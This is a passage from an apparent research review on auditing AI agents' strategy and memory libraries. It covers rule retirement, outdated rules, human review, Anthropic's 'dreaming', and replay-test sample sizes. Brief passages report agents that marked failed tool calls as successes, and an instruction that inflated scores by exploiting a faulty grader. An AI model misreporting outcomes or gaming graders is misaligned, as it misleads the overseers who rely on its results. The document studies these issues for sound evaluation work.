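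Ma and colleagues note that Skill-V never deletes a rule, so it can only narrow the use of a fundamentally flawed one. They also note that its past runs become misleading once the environment changes. Suppose ten stored exports succeeded through the Export button, and the site then moves the function to a Download menu. A correct new checklist would require the Download menu and reject all ten old successes, so Skill-V would not accept the revision. Ma and colleagues suggest giving older runs less weight. GRASP has less of this problem because it reruns its test tasks, provided the test environment has changed along with the real one.

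### Growing without limit and retiring too early

Other researchers have studied how to remove rules from a library in use. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write short Python programs without running them. They chose 100 tasks that the model didn't reliably solve, 60 for learning and 40 for testing. Over 100 rounds, the model wrote rules from groups of similar failures, and the system gave each rule a score:

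c = (successes − failures) / uses

In the standard version, the system retired a rule after at least 100 uses if its score was −0.10 or lower, and kept at most 50 active rules. In the early-retirement version, it retired a rule after 20 uses if the score was zero or lower. The table compares average success in the last ten rounds with that in the first ten, over three repeats.

| Version | Change (percentage points) | Active rules at the end |
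|---|---|---|
| Standard | +32.8 | 50 |
| At most 100 rules | +31.7 | 100 |
| Rules written but never shown to the agent | +0.2 | 42 |
| Early retirement | −1.9 | 2 |

Retiring rules early eliminated the library's benefit. The paper also describes active harm. Scores fell slightly in all three repeats, but a drop of 1.9 points on 40 tasks is less than one task.

Zhang and colleagues use "library drift" for the decline they expect when a library grows without retiring rules. None of their experiments switched retirement off, so they argue for this effect without testing it. Their closest test doubled the limit to 100 rules. Average performance barely changed, but the gain varied much more between repeats, from 17.2 to 44.0 points. The Tencent experiment tested unlimited growth more directly, but had the weaknesses described earlier.

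Letting the agent use no rule mattered more than the limit. When the system always inserted the most similar rule, instead of letting a model decline it, the gain fell to 7.7 points.

### Why success when retrieved is a poor score

Like the usefulness score that Xiong and colleagues used to delete records, c ignores task difficulty. It can even favour a harmful rule over a useful one. Suppose the agent uses rule A on easy tasks and rule B on hard ones:

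| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the rule | 90% | 30% |
| Success with the rule | 85% | 40% |
| Effect of the rule | −5 points | +10 points |
| Score c | +0.70 | −0.20 |
| Decision at a threshold of −0.10 | Keep | Retire |

The system keeps the rule that costs 5 points and drops the one that adds 10.

A threshold of −0.10 means the system retires any rule with a success rate of 45% or less. In the standard version of the experiment, the model started at about 26%. A rule that raised success to 40% would have helped a lot, but the system would still have had about an 87% chance of retiring it after 100 uses. The early version would have had about the same chance of retiring it after only 20 uses. So the longer wait may have helped partly because the agent got more use out of good rules before the system wrongly retired them.

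Zhang and colleagues also derive a guarantee that performance can't fall more than about 35 points below its level without rules. In the derivation, they treat c as if it were the rule's effect. But a rule that lowered success from 95% to 55%, a drop of 40 points, would have a score of +0.10 and stay in the library.

Results from AutoRefine, a system that scores, prunes and refines its rules, give little reason to think that active maintenance is enough. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang and colleagues compared AutoRefine with only storing rules. AutoRefine did worse in six of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, better in two and equally well in one. It also retrieves and writes rules differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pruning.

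A live system can estimate a rule's real effect by randomly withholding it on some of the tasks where the agent would otherwise retrieve it. This is a version of the intervention in *Causal Memory Policy*. Reliable estimates require many tasks, as the worked audit shows.

### When a large library hides good rules

A useful rule can also stop helping because the agent no longer finds it. *More Skills, Worse Agents?* reports that performance fell by up to 21% when a library grew from a small set of helpful skills to 202 skills. The paper attributes the drop mainly to *skill shadowing*, in which the agent chooses the wrong skill more often as the library grows, rather than to *context overhead*, in which the agent chooses correctly but does worse because its prompt is longer.

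The 21% is not a typical effect. According to Zhang's review, *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, it comes from 38 combinations of task and model, involving two models. The researchers chose combinations in which the skills raised success by at least 4 points, which favours cases where chance inflated the benefit. The estimated loss from wrong choices was 14 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 26. The estimated loss from the longer prompt was 7 points, with an interval from −13 to 25. The data are therefore compatible with no effect of prompt length, but also with an effect larger than 14 points.

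*Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) explains the failures differently. As libraries grew, agents loaded fewer skills or none, and they chose other skills instead too rarely to explain the decline. This fits the results of *Skill-Use*. Agents largely resumed loading relevant skills when the descriptions of irrelevant ones were hidden. Choosing a few skills before the task begins also helps, but may leave out one that the agent needs later.

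The size at which a library starts to cause problems depends on the system. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports a controlled test in which models chose the right skill 96% to 98% of the time from libraries of 16 to 32 skills, 78% from 128 and 64% from 256. But in *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026), performance rose until the library had about 200 skills and then levelled off. Those skills came from material that people had made, not from an agent's own runs. In *SkillOps* (2026), as libraries grew from 200 to 2,000 skills, success fell from 42.7% to 35.9% with one retrieval method and rose from 42.7% to 49.0% with another. A rule may therefore stop helping because the agent no longer loads it, and an auditor should check for this before deleting the rule.

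### Rules whose value depends on other rules

Shadowing is one way rules affect each other. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents*, measured such effects by removing skills from a library. Their agent uses about eight skills, such as one for inserting new facts, to manage a memory of long conversations. A skill's contribution is the drop in the agent's score on the same 314 questions when the researchers remove that skill. The system had admitted a new skill because average reward rose by 0.006. In the audit, this skill contributed −0.005, while the insertion skill contributed 0.084. When the researchers removed a skill for recording relationships, the insertion skill's contribution dropped to 0.018.

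The audit can measure a skill's contribution only to within about ±0.04. Of the eight skills, only the insertion skill had a contribution clearly different from zero, and its drop of 0.066 is not far outside the noise. The 0.006 that led the system to admit the new skill was much too small for such an audit to confirm.

Testing each rule by removing it alone can also mislead an auditor, even without noise. Suppose two rules give the same good advice, and having either or both raises success from 60% to 70%. Removing one changes nothing, so each looks useless, but removing both lowers success to 60%. An auditor should delete one and test the library again before deleting the other.

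The *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory, handles such cases by averaging a rule's contribution over the possible combinations of other rules. Each of the two duplicates adds 10 points when the other is absent and nothing when it is present, so each has a value of 5. In a library of eight rules, each rule already has 128 possible combinations of the others, so Zhao and colleagues test a sample of combinations whenever the system considers a new skill.

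Their method accepted one of 12 proposed skills, while the original system accepted six. The original system's late additions lowered its average score across three benchmarks by 1.4 points but raised its score on one of them by 2.5 points, so rejecting them all meant losing that gain.

A skill's value may also depend on the type of work, so a rule can be switched off for one kind of task and kept for others. The insertion skill helped with conversations, but on HotpotQA its estimated contribution was −0.035, which could be chance. The researchers then switched off skills that seemed to make retrieval worse on HotpotQA, without using any correct answers. The insertion skill was among them in five of six libraries, and all six improved, by 2.1 to 8.6 points.

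### Rules that go out of date

A rule can be correct for months and then become false overnight. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, simulated this by changing which tool worked for a task, or what a user preferred, without announcing it. These are the success rates after the change:

| Setting | Keep every entry | No memory | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | 21.0% | 30.9% | 95.0% |
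| Tools run on real files | 20.3% | 29.8% | 95.0% |
| User preferences | 13.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% |

In all three settings, keeping every entry was worse than having no memory. However, the agent was a fixed program, not an LLM. An LLM agent may ignore its memory, so the experiment doesn't show how often one would make the same mistake.

Replacing an old entry with the latest one did not help in the tool experiments, because the system saved only successful runs and an agent that kept using the old tool had none. In a separate test, a language model answered questions with new facts given directly in the text. Simple replacement scored 89.0% in that test, the same as TEPA, and keeping everything scored 58.3%.

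TEPA gives each entry a key for its subject, such as a particular user preference, and counts the later evidence for and against it. If s observations support an entry and f contradict it, its estimated reliability is

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA withdraws an entry if q falls below 0.3. An entry with 20 confirmations would need 49 contradictions to fall that low, so TEPA also withdraws an entry if it has at least three recent results and fewer than 34% of them were successes. Withdrawn entries stay in an archive and can be restored if the old conditions return, which eases the dilemma that Cui and colleagues described. However, the method needs a clear key for each entry, and a general strategy such as "check the Orders page first" has no obvious one.

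Simple vote counts can fail to remove a rule that has become only partly wrong. *Many Steps into One* (2026) analyses ExpeL's counter, which starts at two and deletes a rule at zero, by assuming that each success adds one and each failure subtracts one. Suppose a change raises a rule's failure rate from 5% to 25%. Successes still outnumber failures by three to one, so the count tends to rise. Even a new rule with this failure rate, whose count is still two, has only a (0.25/0.75)², or about 11%, chance of ever being deleted. Under the counters in Agentic Context Engineering, such a rule has at most a 50% chance of ever being retired.

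The paper recommends using a counter to detect a change in a rule's failure rate. In this example, the counter adds 7 after a failure and subtracts 1 after a success, but never goes below zero. While the rule fails 5% of the time, the count falls by 0.6 per use on average. At a failure rate of 25%, it rises by 1 per use on average, and the system retires the rule once the count passes a threshold. In one setting, reaching the threshold took 41 uses, less than a fifth as many as with equal weighting.

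Besides allowing more failures, delay makes an error harder to repair. Chae and colleagues found that the longer an error stayed in memory, the more conclusions agents drew from it, so correcting only the original fact repaired less of the damage.

All these counters depend on knowing when the agent has failed. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents stopped checking a tool's results after using it successfully many times. When the tool then changed without notice, they reported failures as successes, which a counter would have recorded as votes for the outdated rule. If the tool's documentation was incomplete, these agents also did worse than agents without experience.

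*When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) concludes that the only way for an agent to establish whether a stored procedure still works is to check the live environment just before using the procedure. Since every check takes time and money, the agent must choose whether to trust the procedure, check it or solve the task from scratch. Checking is most valuable before an irreversible action, such as sending a payment or deleting files.

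## What human review adds

People can write the rules in a strategy library themselves, approve or reject rules that an agent has written, or correct the library after something has gone wrong. There is good evidence that rules written by people help agents, but it doesn't show that people would notice an agent's false rules, because writing good rules and spotting false ones are different skills.

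### People as authors

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) measured how much human-written skills help on professional tasks such as auditing software dependencies or analysing company filings. Contributors submitted 400 tasks, of which 87 were selected. Each task comes with a set of skills and a program that checks the result. Contributors took the skills from public repositories or based them on their own experience. A skill may explain how to do a kind of work but may not contain the solution to the task. Automated checks screened submissions for leaked answers, and a maintainer then spent at least 30 minutes on each one that passed.

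The researchers tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness (the software that connects the model to its tools). Each combination attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without. The average success rate was 33.9% without the skills and 50.5% with them, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The gain in an earlier version of the benchmark, which Jiang and colleagues cite, was 16.2 points.

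In three of the combinations, the agent also wrote its own skills and then attempted the task with only those. The table gives the change in success rate compared with no skills, in percentage points.

| Harness and model | Human-written skills | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 | −11.5 |

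The earlier version found a much smaller loss from self-written skills. Jiang and colleagues put it at 1.3 points, while Zhang and colleagues, in *Library Drift*, cite the result as no change. The models and some of the tasks changed between versions, so the larger loss in the current version isn't evidence that agents have become worse at writing skills. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), the current set shares 79 of its 87 tasks with an earlier set of 86, and some of the shared tasks have new instructions or skills.

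Human-written skills probably help less on ordinary work than Li and colleagues measured, because they rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. The gain also depends on the agent finding the right skill. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) used 84 SkillsBench tasks and made the search progressively harder, from telling the agent to load the human-written skills to making it pick them out from among others. Performance dropped substantially, even though the human-written skills were always available.

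None of this shows that a reviewer would catch a false rule. The contributors wrote down what they already knew, and nobody asked them to judge an agent's skills. Someone who knows how to audit software dependencies can write a good guide to it, but that knowledge doesn't help them decide whether a particular web shop's export needs a date filter. The self-written skills also differ from the rules in a strategy library, because the agent wrote them before attempting the task and had no past runs to misread. Some of the loss had causes other than false content. In the runs, Li and colleagues found skills that were wrong but written with confidence, but also skills that the agent never found again and cases where writing the skills interfered with the task.

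Human-written skills sometimes seemed to do harm too, with lower average success on 13 of the 87 tasks. But each task had only 54 attempts per condition, so chance could easily account for even the largest drop, 7.4 percentage points, which is a difference of four attempts.

### People as gatekeepers

To judge whether human approval works, we would need to know how many false rules reviewers reject and how many sound ones they reject by mistake. None of the experiments described so far measured either. The "human evaluation" in the study by Xiong and colleagues was done by a program, and the two annotators in *Hippo* judged whether runs had succeeded by luck, not whether the rules were true.

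*The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a survey of 435 papers on always-on agents, which found that researchers focus more on storing and retrieving information than on governing or removing it.

Both figures matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent has written 40 rules, and 10 of them are false.

| Reviewer | False rules rejected | Sound rules rejected | False share of approved rules |
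|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 of 10 | 0 of 30 | 25% |
| Discerning | 7 of 10 | 6 of 30 | 11% |
| Strict but undiscerning | 3 of 10 | 9 of 30 | 25% |

The third reviewer rejects 12 rules and may appear careful, but the library is no more accurate afterwards. With fairly little work, an experiment could show whether real reviewers resemble the first, second or third. Researchers would take rules whose effects they had already measured in replay tests, show them to reviewers without the results, and count both kinds of mistake.

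### Correcting notes after the fact

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) starts from the problem that any agent with a memory must decide what is worth remembering before it knows what will happen next. One remedy, which Anthropic calls *dreaming*, is to have a model reread past sessions between tasks and revise the notes made from them.

박 (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기*, a Korean summary of the research, describes four layers of memory:

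- transcripts, the raw records of what the user asked and what the agent did and saw
- notes, which the agent writes about whatever it considers important
- organised pages, such as a wiki with links between subjects
- a short text that the agent receives at the start of every session

Dreaming works across these layers. It corrects notes, merges duplicates, links pages and selects what goes in the short text. In this report's terms, it is another distillation step, where the transcripts are the trajectories and many of the notes are rules.

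One experiment tested whether Claude could learn from notes alone. Claude answered a series of questions by querying a database. After each answer, it saw the correct one and could write a note for later. Every question began in a new session, so only the notes carried over. With memory, Opus 5.5's average score rose from 0.655 to 0.838, and Sonnet 5.5's rose from 0.644 to 0.833.

An older model, Sonnet 4.6, filled scattered files with guesses about why its answers had been wrong, and often neither tested the guesses nor reread the files, according to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese report on the research. Its score almost doubled when its prompt told it to read the notes before answering and to test its guesses explicitly. Because the prompt added both instructions at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the testing. Opus 5 was the first model whose notes mostly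 recorded a rule together with how it knew the rule was right.

In another experiment, Claude models played *Pokémon Red* with a folder for notes. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files and won one badge, the game's measure of progress. Fable 5 had about ten files and four badges. Sonnet 3.7 recorded every battle, item and character, and these records kept going out of date. At one point it spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move in the game. The old notes clearly wasted time. But Fable 5 is a far stronger model and would probably have won more badges with any set of notes, so the difference in badges doesn't measure how much harm the old notes did.

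Fable 5 threw seven balls at a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, and missed every time. It then waited a little longer between button presses and caught the Magikarp at once. In its notes, it wrote a rule to change the button rhythm after three or more failures. This rule has the same structure as the one about the date filter, though 机器之心 presents it as a strategy that the model had worked out. If each ball has a one in three chance of working, seven misses in a row will happen about 6% of the time, and the next ball will still succeed a third of the time whatever the rhythm. The timing may have mattered, but a single catch isn't enough evidence to show that it did.

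### What rereading can and cannot correct

The clearest success for dreaming came from the same game. The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. Near the entrance is a ledge that drops the player back onto the road they came by. Claude used a nearby building, the Pokémon Center, as a landmark, but wrongly noted that it was on the east side of the mountain. When Claude left the building, it therefore thought it had already crossed Mt. Moon and recorded it as done. A few steps later it fell off the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so it concluded it had walked too far west.

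InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026) reports that, during dreaming, Claude compared its notes with the original record of the session, found a mistake and corrected it. Claude then crossed the cave and reached the next city, while the version that kept the faulty notes never got past the mountain.

This is one case, and the error was a misremembered fact, which dreaming is well suited to catch because the reread transcript contradicts the note. No transcript contradicts the rule about the date filter, so rereading would only seem to confirm it. To correct a mistaken cause, dreaming needs sessions in which the agent did something else.

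Organised pages brought smaller benefits. Claude spent 128 sessions building a wiki from about 350,000 internal documents of Stainless, a software company, and InternetUA reports that accuracy on 25 test questions rose from 13% to 48%. 박 reports that on 25 questions about company documents, answers by Opus 5 met 61% of the grading criteria with a wiki and search, and 53% with ordinary search alone. With so few questions, that gap could be due to chance. On a task that mostly required finding a single document, the wiki had no clear advantage.

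### What a developer can inspect or undo

Anthropic released dreaming to developers as a research preview in May 2026. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled process over which developers decide how much control to keep. Dreaming can draw on the sessions of several agents (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so one agent's mistaken lesson could reach all the others.

*Claude Managed Agents*, an independent guide to the platform, explains that dreaming writes its results to a new memory store and leaves the old one unchanged. Developers can also make a store read-only. According to notes from an Anthropic workshop on jc-aiwiki, developers can view and edit the files, and each edit creates a new version.

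A developer can therefore compare the two stores before letting an agent use the new one, and keep the old store if the new one looks worse. The Tencent experiment lacked this useful safeguard. But the comparison shows only what changed, not whether the change was right, and if the developer goes back to the old store, the next round of dreaming can still read the same sessions.

### What to put in front of the reviewer

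A reviewer who sees only the sentence "Set the date filter on the Orders page before exporting a report" has no basis for a decision. Here is what a fuller record might contain (the replay results are invented):

| Evidence | For the date-filter rule |
|---|---|
| Source run | One export timed out, the agent set the filter, and the next export worked |
| Runs without the step | No second attempt without the filter |
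| Stated conditions | Every report, with no exceptions |
| Lineage | The agent had the rule in its prompt during all four later exports that seem to confirm it |
| Replay test | 16 of 20 exports worked with the rule, and 16 of 20 without it |

With this record, a reviewer needs no special knowledge of the web shop to see that the rule lacks support.

Source runs matter because the Mt. Moon error was visible only in the original record. A log alone may not be enough, because Trace2Skill's log-only analyst often blamed the wrong thing. So the record should also include the files the agent produced and, where possible, the correct result.

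The reviewer also needs to see both failures and successes. With successes alone, as in the README example, a common habit can look like a cause of success. When Anthropic told Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 to record only their failures in the database experiment, both models lost most of the benefit of memory, according to 机器之心. That experiment measured the agents' scores, not anyone's ability to review notes, but a reviewer who saw only failures would lack the same information.

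Even experts can easily leave out the conditions for using a skill. Li and colleagues looked at runs in which human-written skills seemed to do harm. Some skills prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure, some replaced a better method the agent would have used anyway, and others sent it to a tool it couldn't debug. In each case, the skill presented one correct way of working but not when to use it. They suggest that every skill state its expected cost, the limits of its use and a simpler alternative.

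Lineage tells the reviewer whether the confirmations are independent, which the four later exports are not.

Finally, the replay test should use the same model and harness as the agent that will read the rule. With the same human-written skills, Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code but only 11.1 in another harness, OpenHands. A label such as "confirmed" can't replace the test results. Sonnet 5 reasonably marked its answers as confirmed after the grader had accepted them, but the same label on a rule might mean only that a run had succeeded.

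This list is based on the ways rules go wrong. An experiment like the one described above could test whether people judge rules better when they have such a record.

### Too many rules to read

One objection to human review is the time it takes. The unfiltered agent in the Tencent experiment wrote about 35 rules per round. If each rule took half an hour to review, as the shortest SkillsBench review did, reviewing one round would take more than 17 hours, even though the agent had attempted only 50 tasks.

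How serious this is depends partly on how much the agent writes. InternetUA reports that Sonnet 3.7's *Pokémon* notes ran to about 978,000 characters and Fable 5's to about 43,400. At six characters per word and 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need about 11 hours to read the first set and about half an hour to read the second. Automatic tests can also reduce the amount to review. After five rounds, the filtered library at Tencent had 37 rules instead of 179.

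A reviewer can also read selectively, starting with the rules that could do the most damage:

expected harm = uses × chance that the rule is false × cost of each false use

Suppose the agent uses the date-filter rule 200 times a month, the rule has a 50% chance of being false, and each needless filter costs 10 cents in computing. The expected harm is $10 a month. A rule about refund eligibility might be used only four times a month and have a 10% chance of being false, but if each mistake costs $300, the expected harm is $120 a month. Reviewers should check the refund rule first, even though it is used less and is more likely to be true.

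The inputs to this formula are rough. Nobody knows how often the agent will use a new rule, so rules about payments, deletions and other irreversible actions need review before their first use. Anything in the short text that the agent reads at the start of every session also belongs near the top of the list. A rule that the agent seldom uses can still have many descendants, and their uses should count towards its total.

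A rule may also have a low use count because retrieval fails to supply it. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes an agent that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but automatically received only six memory entries, chosen before it saw the task. Those entries included the right rule on 40 of the 154 occasions when it would have been useful. Such rules would look unimportant in a ranking by use, but a later improvement to retrieval could bring them all into use at once, without anyone having read them.

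A reviewer can check a random sample of the rules that nobody reads individually to estimate how many are false. If the reviewer checks 30 of them thoroughly and finds no false ones, probably fewer than 10% of the rest are false. The estimate depends on how reliably the reviewer recognises false rules.

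## A worked audit of a library of 60 rules

This example uses an invented library of 60 rules, written by an agent that runs the administration site of a web shop. All figures without a named source are also invented. Six of the rules are harmful. Using one of them lowers the agent's success rate on the task from 60% to 50%. The other 54 do not lower success, although some of them, including the rule about the date filter, are false. The auditor does not know how many rules are harmful or false, which ones they are, or how much the harmful ones lower success.

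### Freezing the library and recording its lineage

The auditor first copies the library, because a rule that the agent added during the audit would spoil the replay tests. The copy also lets the auditor reverse any later deletion. The auditor records the model, the harness, the retrieval settings and the version of the site, then sets aside tasks that none of the rules came from, some for testing rules and the rest for a final check.

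The lineage record lists, for each rule, the runs it came from, the rules in the agent's prompt during those runs, and the rules shown to the distilling model. If the system kept no such log, creation dates give a loose upper limit on how many descendants a rule has, because a rule can descend only from older ones. The tenth rule written, for example, could have up to 50. Checking lineage reduces the evidence for the date-filter rule from five successful exports to one.

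### Labelling the evidence

A model, the classifier, now reads each rule together with its source runs and gives it one of five labels.

| Label | What the records contain |
|---|---|
| Reported event | It happened in a particular run |
| Observed pattern | Two things went together over several runs, counting successes and failures |
| Tested cause | Somebody changed one thing, kept the rest the same, and the outcome changed |
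| Local fact | The site showed it, and anyone can look again |
| Unsupported | The claim goes beyond anything in the records |

Here are four of the 60 rules:

| Rule | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Always set the date filter on the Orders page before exporting a report." | One timeout, then one success | Unsupported |
| "Price updates for more than 200 products at once often fail." | 9 of 12 large updates failed, and 2 of 30 small ones | Observed pattern |
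| "Reload the stock page before changing a quantity." | Of the same 60 edits, 51 worked with a reload and 33 without | Tested cause |
| "Refunds under $100 need no approval." | The settings page showed this limit in March | Local fact |

The auditor labels the strongest claim that a rule's advice depends on. The date-filter rule also contains a reported event (the timeout and the later success), which the auditor could keep as a note. The price rule is a reason to be careful with large updates, but it doesn't show that size causes the failures, because staff may run the large updates at busy times.

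The labels describe the evidence for each rule, not its usefulness. An unsupported rule may be good advice, and a local fact may be out of date. The classifier flags every rule it labels unsupported.

### How far to trust the flags

Suppose the classifier flags 5 of the 6 harmful rules and 8 of the other 54.

| | Harmful | Not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 46 | 47 |

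Only 5 of the 13 flagged rules (38%) are harmful, and one harmful rule isn't flagged. The other eight flagged rules are false alarms, including the date-filter rule, which is incorrect but doesn't lower success.

The 38% depends on how common harmful rules are. If h is the share of harmful rules, t the share of those that the classifier flags, and f the share of other rules that it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

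ht / (ht + (1 − h)f)

With the same classifier and h = 2%, a library of 1,000 rules would contain 20 harmful ones. The classifier would flag about 17 of them and about 145 of the other 980, so only about 10% of the rules it flagged would be harmful. At the same rate, a library of 60 rules would contain about one harmful rule, and the auditor would have to test about ten flagged rules to find it.

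Real classifiers may be much worse than this one if they have to predict whether a rule helps. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave LLM judges the records of agents using 100 different skills on 11 command-line tasks. The judges picked the better of two skills 45% to 49% of the time, no better than chance. Of the skills they accepted as improvements, 39% to 58% made the agent worse, compared with 30.5% of all the skills, though the margins of error are wide. A classifier that flagged 13 of the 60 rules at random would catch 1.3 of the six harmful ones on average.

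Models do better when the answer is in the text. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 judged whether each of 68 skill edits increased or decreased the tendency to seek out data, and matched the human labels every time. The five labels fall between these two cases, because the classifier has to compare a rule with its records but doesn't have to predict the rule's effect. The nearest measurement is in *EvoSpatial* (2026), where a model judged whether agents had applied their skills properly. It agreed with people on 84% of cases involving skills, accepted 9% of the unsupported ones, and repeated its verdict 90% of the time.

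A high catch rate means little without the false alarm rate. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in correct runs and showed a judge only the user's request and the agent's final reply. Four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, yet the judge flagged 34% to 76% of those runs, depending on the kind. Its input was the same as for the correct runs, so it could not have detected the faults and must have flagged the correct runs just as often. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the false alarm rate from the catch rate. For the invented classifier, this gives 83% minus 15%, or 68 percentage points.

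An auditor can measure both rates beforehand by taking 40 rules with well-checked evidence, changing one claim in a copy of each, and running the classifier on the originals and the altered copies. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so this test probably overstates the classifier's accuracy somewhat.

### Choosing what to check first

The table of flags supplies the probability that the earlier formula for expected harm needs: 38% for a flagged rule and 1 in 47, about 2%, for the others. A harmful rule spoils one use in ten. For the refund rule, with 40 uses a month and a cost of $300 per mistake, the result is

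40 × 0.021 × 0.1 × $300 ≈ $26 a month

A flagged rule about product tags, with 200 uses a month and a cost of $1 per mistake, comes to about $8. So the auditor checks the refund rule first, although the classifier passed it. The rule states a local fact, so the auditor can check it with one visit to the settings page, where the limit is now $50. This is the harmful rule that the classifier missed. It was true when the agent wrote it, and nothing in the agent's records could have revealed the change.

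How often a rule is used belongs in this ranking, but that can't settle whether to keep the rule, even when combined with how often the agent succeeds after retrieving it. In *R2 Flow*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted 12 harmful skills in a library. A version of their system that ranked skills only by their share of use kept eight of the 12. The full version, which also estimated whether each skill raised or lowered the agent's reward, kept one.

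### How many runs a replay test needs

The 13 flagged rules go to a replay test. If p₀ is the success rate without the rule and p₁ the rate with it, the number of runs needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference, called the power, at 80%. Zeng and colleagues use a formula of the same form to compare methods. To detect a fall from 60% to 50%, the bracket is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49, and n = 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 runs per arm. The filler control would add a third arm of the same size.

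| Success with the rule (60% without) | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 20% | 20 |
| 40% | 95 |
| 50% | 385 |
| 55% | 1,531 |
| 59% | about 37,800 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it, so the choice of tasks matters. A rule that applies to one task in ten and lowers success on those tasks by 10 points lowers overall success by only 1 point. The auditor can detect the effect with 385 runs per arm on tasks where the agent would retrieve the rule, but would need about 37,800 per arm on tasks drawn from all the agent's work.

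A replay test is also unreliable if its grader is faulty. Zeng and colleagues found that a single sentence telling the agent to write computed values into a spreadsheet, never formulas, raised the scores of three models by 26 to 40 points because the grader read every formula as an empty cell. With a repaired grader, the complete sets of evolved instructions raised scores by only about 6 points. Before the auditor labels a rule a tested cause, someone should check that the rule improves the work and not just the grade.

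### What 14 tasks can show

In the joint tests of the Tencent experiment, Shang and colleagues used 14 tasks with three runs each, which makes 42 runs per arm. If all the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between the arms is

√((0.24 + 0.25) / 42) ≈ 0.108

or about 11 points, slightly more than the harm the auditor wants to detect. A rule that lowers success from 60% to 50% would pass a "no worse than before" test about 21% of the time, counting ties as passes. A rule that makes no difference would fail about 46% of the time. If the auditor used this test on all 60 rules and deleted those that failed, about one of the six harmful rules would survive and about 25 harmless ones would go. With a single run per task, the harmful rule would pass about 37% of the time.

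The independence assumption is wrong in practice because some tasks are easy and others nearly impossible. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the agent would have solved 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 0.5% all five times. It actually solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times.

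If both arms of a replay test use the same tasks, differences in difficulty largely cancel out, so the true error is below 11 points. But repeating a task provides no information about tasks outside the sample. If a rule affects only one task in ten, there is a 23% chance (0.9¹⁴) that it affects none of the 14 tasks.

Small tests have worked well in one study and failed in another. Zeng and colleagues found that a single run per task picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time. Moll and colleagues obtained most of GRASP's gain with small tests, reaching a final accuracy of 82.3% with 16 test tasks, 88.8% with 36 and 86.5% with 72. The results probably differ because GRASP's edits had large effects. In its medical tasks, one rule about the format of an order can fix a whole type of task, and the accepted edits cleared the threshold by a median of three tasks. A small test should come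 first in an audit because it is good at finding rules that cause failures in most of the tasks they affect.

### Saving runs with paired tasks

When both arms use the same tasks, the auditor can ignore every task with the same result in both and count only those that changed. If d is the share of tasks that changed and Δ the difference in success, the number of tasks needed is about

n = 7.85 × (d − Δ²) / Δ²

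For Δ = 0.1, pairing saves nothing if half the tasks change, but a lot if few do:

| Share of tasks that change | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 385 |
| 42% | 325 |
| 30% | 228 |
| 23% | 169 |

Two of these shares come from real agents. In SkillGen, Ma and colleagues report a skill that fixed 51 of 255 tasks and broke 57, so the outcome changed on 42% of the tasks. They describe it as a harmful skill that passed their check, but a split of 57 to 51 could easily arise by chance.

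The 23% is an estimate of the share of tasks on which two runs of an identical agent disagree. The scores of the agent that solved 34.4% of tasks had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs on the same 500 tasks, which implies that any two runs disagreed on about 2 × 500 × 0.015² ≈ 23% of tasks. Independent coin tosses would have given a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so reusing the same tasks removed about half of the variance. Both figures are rough because they come from only ten runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation from the same study that detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36 runs of all 500 tasks, or 18,000 attempts, per arm.

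A harmful rule causes additional changes in outcome, so the auditor plans for 30% of tasks to have different outcomes in the two arms. Each rule then needs 228 tasks, or 456 runs across both arms, and the 13 flagged rules need 5,928 runs in total.

The auditor can save more by stopping tests early. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats each test as a series of bets. To test whether a rule is harmful, the auditor starts with a stake of 1. A task that succeeds only without the rule multiplies the stake by 1.5, and one that succeeds only with it multiplies the stake by 0.5. When the stake reaches 20, the auditor stops and removes the rule. Eight wins in a row are enough, as are 11 wins and two losses. If the rule isn't harmful, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the auditor checks it.

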